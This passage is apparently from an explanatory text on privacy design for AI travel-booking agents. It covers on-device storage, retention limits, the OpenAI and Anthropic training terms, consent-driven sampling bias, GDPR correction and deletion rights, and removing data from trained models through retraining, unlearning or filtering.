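The company can keep a traveller's profile and records on her own device. Microsoft took this approach with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes snapshots of the screen so the user can search them later. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, Recall is off until the user turns it on. The snapshots are encrypted and stay on the computer, and Recall doesn't share them with Microsoft. An employer can allow Recall on work computers but can't turn it on for an employee.

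Storing data on the user's device protects her from the company, but it doesn't protect other people whose information appears on her screen. In 2025, the messaging service Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, because Microsoft's Recall feature would otherwise have stored messages that the senders expected to disappear.

It also greatly limits what the developer can learn, because nobody can pool the records to train a shared model or investigate why an agent failed. If the traveller loses her phone and has no backup, the agent faces the new-user problem again. And if the agent runs on a company's servers, each booking still sends part of her profile there. In *federated learning*, each device trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the model. This recovers some of what pooling would have taught the model, but the changes can still reveal something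 about the data.

The other remedy is to delete records early. Article 5 lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, but doesn't set a number of days. If the traveller flies every three months and the company deletes everything after 30 days, the agent never has two trips to compare. To tell her "on your last five trips you paid extra for a short connection", it needs records going back 15 months.

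Instead of keeping everything for 15 months, a company can keep only the flights it offered and the one she picked, and delete the conversation once the deadline for complaints or refunds has passed. After that, nobody can check her words to see what a note meant, or reprocess them with a better model.

Preference drift also limits how long a note is worth keeping. The seat example assumes a one-in-ten chance that the preference changes with each booking, so a note has a 53% chance of still being right after six bookings and 48% after seven. By then it is more likely wrong than right, so the agent should ask again or delete it. This expiry rule protects her privacy with almost no loss in what the agent learns.

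### Who may train on it

A builder should ask separately for permission to have an agent remember a user's seat preference and permission to have a company train on her conversations. The large assistants also separate these permissions. The rules below are from the terms OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 for personal accounts. Both companies revise their terms often, so a builder should check the current versions.

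| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | Yes, unless the user turns it off | The user chooses, on a screen where the permission was already switched on |
| Retention | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 days | Five years with permission to train, 30 days without |
| Conversations the user rates | OpenAI may train on them even if the user has turned training off | Anthropic keeps the feedback for five years |
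| Business accounts | No training by default | No training under these terms |

The third row affects anyone who relies on ratings. If a ChatGPT user has turned off training but taps thumbs-down on one answer, they give OpenAI permission to train on the whole conversation. Users may rate less once they know this, or share far more than they intended because they don't. A booking agent could instead send only the rating and the flight it refers to, and ask before sending the messages.

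A court can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete user data. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order ended later that year.

Companies that build agents for other businesses face a further restriction. Their contracts often let them use "anonymised" customer data to improve their own products. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* explains that under the EDPB's July 2026 draft on anonymization, data isn't anonymous for a supplier acting on a client's instructions if the client can still identify the people in it. For example, if an airline hires a developer to run its agent and can match each record to a booking, the GDPR still applies to the developer's copy even if the developer removes the names.

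### Who says yes

Asking for permission changes which users the developer learns from. Suppose that 20% of users let the company use their data, and they approve 80% of the agent's actions. The other 80% would approve only 50%, but the company never sees their verdicts. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The data show 80% approval. The true figure is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%.

Ten times as many users with the same habits would give the same misleading 80%, with a smaller margin of error. We also can't calculate from the data how far the 80% is from the true figure, which could be anywhere from 16%, if the silent users approved nothing, to 96%, if they approved everything.

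The gap is plausible because people who like a service may be more willing to share data with it. If the developer trains on these verdicts, the agent learns the tastes of its most satisfied customers. This bias adds to the effect of uneven rating rates, since a user can share their data and never rate anything.

An opt-out excludes fewer people. If 10% of the same users opt out and would approve 20% of actions, while the remaining 90% approve 60%, the true approval rate is again 56%. The rate in the collected data is now 60%, so the error falls from 24 points to 4. Companies therefore have a statistical reason to prefer legitimate interest to consent, but it is weaker if most of the people who stay in never noticed they had a choice.

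A developer who relies on consent can still check for the bias. The company has to process cancellations and refunds for every customer, so it can compare the rates for people who share their data with the rates for those who don't, provided its stated purposes include this check. If people who share their data cancel 2% of bookings and the others cancel 6%, the approval figure is probably too high. The company can also ask a random sample of the others one question about their last booking. Some won't answer, but even a few dozen replies would narrow the range between 16% and 96%.

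### Inspecting, correcting and deleting

The GDPR gives the traveller the right to get a copy of her data and to have errors corrected. If the agent stores her profile as notes in plain sentences, it can show her those notes, each with its date and the trip it came from. If she changes "prefers cheap flights" to "preferred cheap flights until March", the agent can follow the correction in its next booking.

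Deleting a note takes a little more care, because the agent may have stored the same information elsewhere. If the old bookings remain, a program that summarizes her history could recreate the note. The company has to delete or mark the records behind the note and remove copies from summaries, search indexes and eventually backups. It should also exclude those records from the next round of training.

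Removing a user's messages from a model that has already trained on them is much harder, because no particular group of parameters contains them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) nevertheless considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model. In its view, regulators should accept that a model is anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question.

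The company has three main options:

- It can retrain the model without her data. This is the most reliable method, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. If the developer has split the data into ten parts, trained a separate model on each and combined their answers, it only has to retrain one of the ten. Each model then learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate.
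- It can adjust the existing model to weaken the influence of her data, which researchers call *unlearning*. This costs less, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. The EDPB cautiously describes such methods as techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data.
- It can filter the model's answers so that her details don't appear. The details may still be in the model, and a differently worded question may get past the filter.

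If a company unlawfully trained a model on a user's data, a regulator can order it to erase part or all of the dataset or, depending on the case, the model itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

Keeping her data out of the model is much easier than removing it later. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object in time. This would rule out a schedule like Cursor's, with a new version as often as every five hours. A booking company that waits 60 days loses little, because travellers' tastes seldom change that fast.

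The traveller's influence on a shared model also depends on what the model learns from her. If it learns to ask about layovers from thousands of people's messages, hers contribute very little to that skill, and the skill reveals nothing about her. But a model can memorize a single distinctive passage, such as her passport number or an unusual story, and repeat it to someone else. A developer can therefore remove such details before training and keep her personal tastes in the profile. If the developer also trains a small add-on to the model for her alone, it should store the add-on separately so that it can be deleted with her account.
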